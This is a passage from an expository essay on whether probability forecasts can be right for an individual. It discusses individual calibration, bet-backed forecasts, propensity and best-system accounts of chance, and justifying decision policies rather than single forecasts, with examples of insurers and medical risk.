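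Calibration for each individual is of little use on its own. A forecaster could always give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 years, centred 1,282 years in the future when r is 0.1 and 1,282 years in the past when r is 0.9. The curve's cumulative probability at any remaining lifetime between 0 and 100 years would then be within about 4 percentage points of r, so the forecaster would be almost perfectly calibrated for each individual without knowing anything about anyone.

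Zhao and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to be both sharp and individually calibrated. When they forecast crime rates in different communities, putting more weight on individual calibration improved calibration in the worst-calibrated groups but made the forecasts less sharp. Ordinary recalibration improved average calibration over all communities but did little for those groups. They also simulated a bank that forecasts its customers' creditworthiness. When customers applied at random, the bank did worse with individually calibrated forecasts than with ordinary ones. It did better with them when customers knew their own creditworthiness and applied only if they expected to gain, because the forecasts' random element left fewer systematic errors to exploit.

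The forecasts lose much of their sharpness when people's outcomes really vary, because each forecast must be wide enough to put every likely outcome near the point r. Sam may also get two different answers if he asks twice, and averaging them would break the guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues left yes-or-no outcomes for future work, and randomizing the forecast fails for those outcomes under the usual definition of calibration. Suppose that Sam's chance of dying is 15% and that the forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to tell him 5% or 25%. The toss has no effect on Sam's health, so he has a 15% chance of dying whichever number he hears, and only a forecast of 15% would be calibrated for him.

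Zhao and Ermon offer a different kind of protection, in which the forecaster backs each forecast with a bet. Suppose Alice gains $10 if a treatment works and loses $2 if it does not. The forecaster says it has a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4. She agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if it works, and he agrees to pay her $6 if it does not. She ends up with $4 either way, even if the forecast was wrong. If her true chance was only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. But he makes such bets with many people and can adjust his forecasts after his losses, so his average loss shrinks towards zero even if some customers try to exploit him. He can therefore guarantee each person's payoff while being right only on average, but Alice's true chance remains unknown.

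### Whether Sam has a chance of his own

None of these results proves that individual chances do not exist, because a quantity can be real even if no test reveals it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1959 that probabilities are propensities, or physical tendencies of a particular situation. On this view, a coin toss has a tendency to produce heads in the way that arsenic has a tendency to kill. Sam would have a chance of dying this year whether or not anybody could measure it, and a forecast for him alone could be right or wrong.

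The propensity view is most convincing in physics. All atoms of a radioactive isotope are alike in every way that affects their decay, so the frequency among many atoms is a good guide to the chance for any one of them. Sam belongs to no such natural group. Dawid objects that the propensity view gives little guidance on how to find a value except by going back to frequencies in groups. He treats a risk as a personal probability, formed from all the available information and testable only together with many others. He says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things", so nobody should judge him on how well he estimates them.

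Höltgen (2026) describes a related difficulty with Popper's propensities in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. A propensity belongs to a set of repeatable conditions, and choosing those conditions means ignoring everything else about the situation, just as choosing a reference class does. Quantum mechanics does not remove this difficulty, even if the world is partly random, because nobody could calculate the quantum probability of a coin toss, let alone of Sam's death. That probability might also be very different from the numbers that doctors and insurers use successfully.

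The philosopher David Lewis had a more modest account of chance, in which chances are the probabilities given by the best overall system of laws, meaning the one that best balances simplicity against how much it explains. If one system were clearly best, it would give Sam a definite probability. Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that one is, and Höltgen compares this with Dawid's suggestion that the probability might settle at some middle level of detail.

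### Assigning an error to Sam

One can also assign an error to Sam without assuming he has a true chance. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, choose a group of people similar to him and subtract the group's death rate from its average forecast. A positive result means the forecasts for people like Sam are too high on average. This is consistent with the proof that no score for single answers averages to the ECE, because the error depends on other people's outcomes as well as his.

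It also depends on the group. Here are the errors of the age score at Sam:

| People counted as similar to Sam | Average forecast | Deaths | Error at Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the same forecast | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| All non-smokers | 20% | 10% | +10 points |
| Old non-smokers | 30% | 15% | +15 points |

The usual test of calibration, which groups people by forecast, corresponds to the first row. Höltgen and Williamson think this grouping became standard partly because the people who checked early weather forecasts had only the forecasts and outcomes, not the information behind the forecasts. Grouping people by similar characteristics can reveal errors that cancel out among people with the same forecast.

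A smaller group can match Sam more closely, but its measured error is noisier. If everyone in the group has a 15% chance, the error measured from ten people has a standard deviation of 11 points, compared with 1.6 points for 500 people. With more data, the group can grow while also matching Sam more closely. Höltgen and Williamson proved that the measured error then approaches the true one, averaged over people, provided that a true distribution exists, an assumption they call questionable. The proof also needs a measure of similarity, and the data do not determine whether a smoker of Sam's age is more like him than a younger non-smoker is.

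### Justifying policies instead of single forecasts

Höltgen denies that the reference class problem is a problem. In his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method that turns selected facts about a situation into a number. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases, and one should choose a method likely to be calibrated on the sets that matter for the decisions at hand.

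Suppose an insurer pays the same amount for every death. If it insures all 1,000 old people, the age score correctly predicts 300 deaths. If it insures all 1,000 non-smokers, the smoking score correctly predicts 100. If it insures only the 500 old non-smokers, 75 people die, but the age score predicts 150 deaths and the smoking score predicts 50. The insurer can therefore tell which score is good enough for its business without knowing any customer's true risk. The full table gives the right total in all three cases, so calibrated methods are not all equally good.

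Höltgen proves more generally that if the forecasts add up to the number of events among all the cases with the same stakes, a policy's total expected benefit equals the total benefit it produces. He therefore thinks that one can justify policies but not single actions. After the fact, the best decision about Sam depends only on whether he died, not on his forecast. But one can assess the rule behind the decision over all the cases to which it applies.

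Past calibration is evidence for such a rule if future cases come from the same population. If a method's forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average across a large population, at most about 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points.

The argument works better for an insurer than for Sam, who makes few decisions with stakes this high. Höltgen concedes that someone choosing a cancer treatment cannot expect forecasts to be calibrated over a handful of such choices, and he suggests more caution there than in everyday cases. He still thinks a good record gives some reason, however small, to believe a single forecast. On his account, Jolie was right to treat the 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that the figure depended on the method used to produce it.

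Somebody still has to decide which facts the method may use. Dawid discusses a prisoner whose release depends on the risk that he will commit a violent act. More detailed information could give a sharper forecast, but it would also make it harder to show that the forecasts are valid. Dawid suggests that courts might accept a forecast based on a few simple characteristics, perhaps set by law. A prisoner could then appeal on the ground that the forecast ignored something relevant about him, but he would have to make the case for it.
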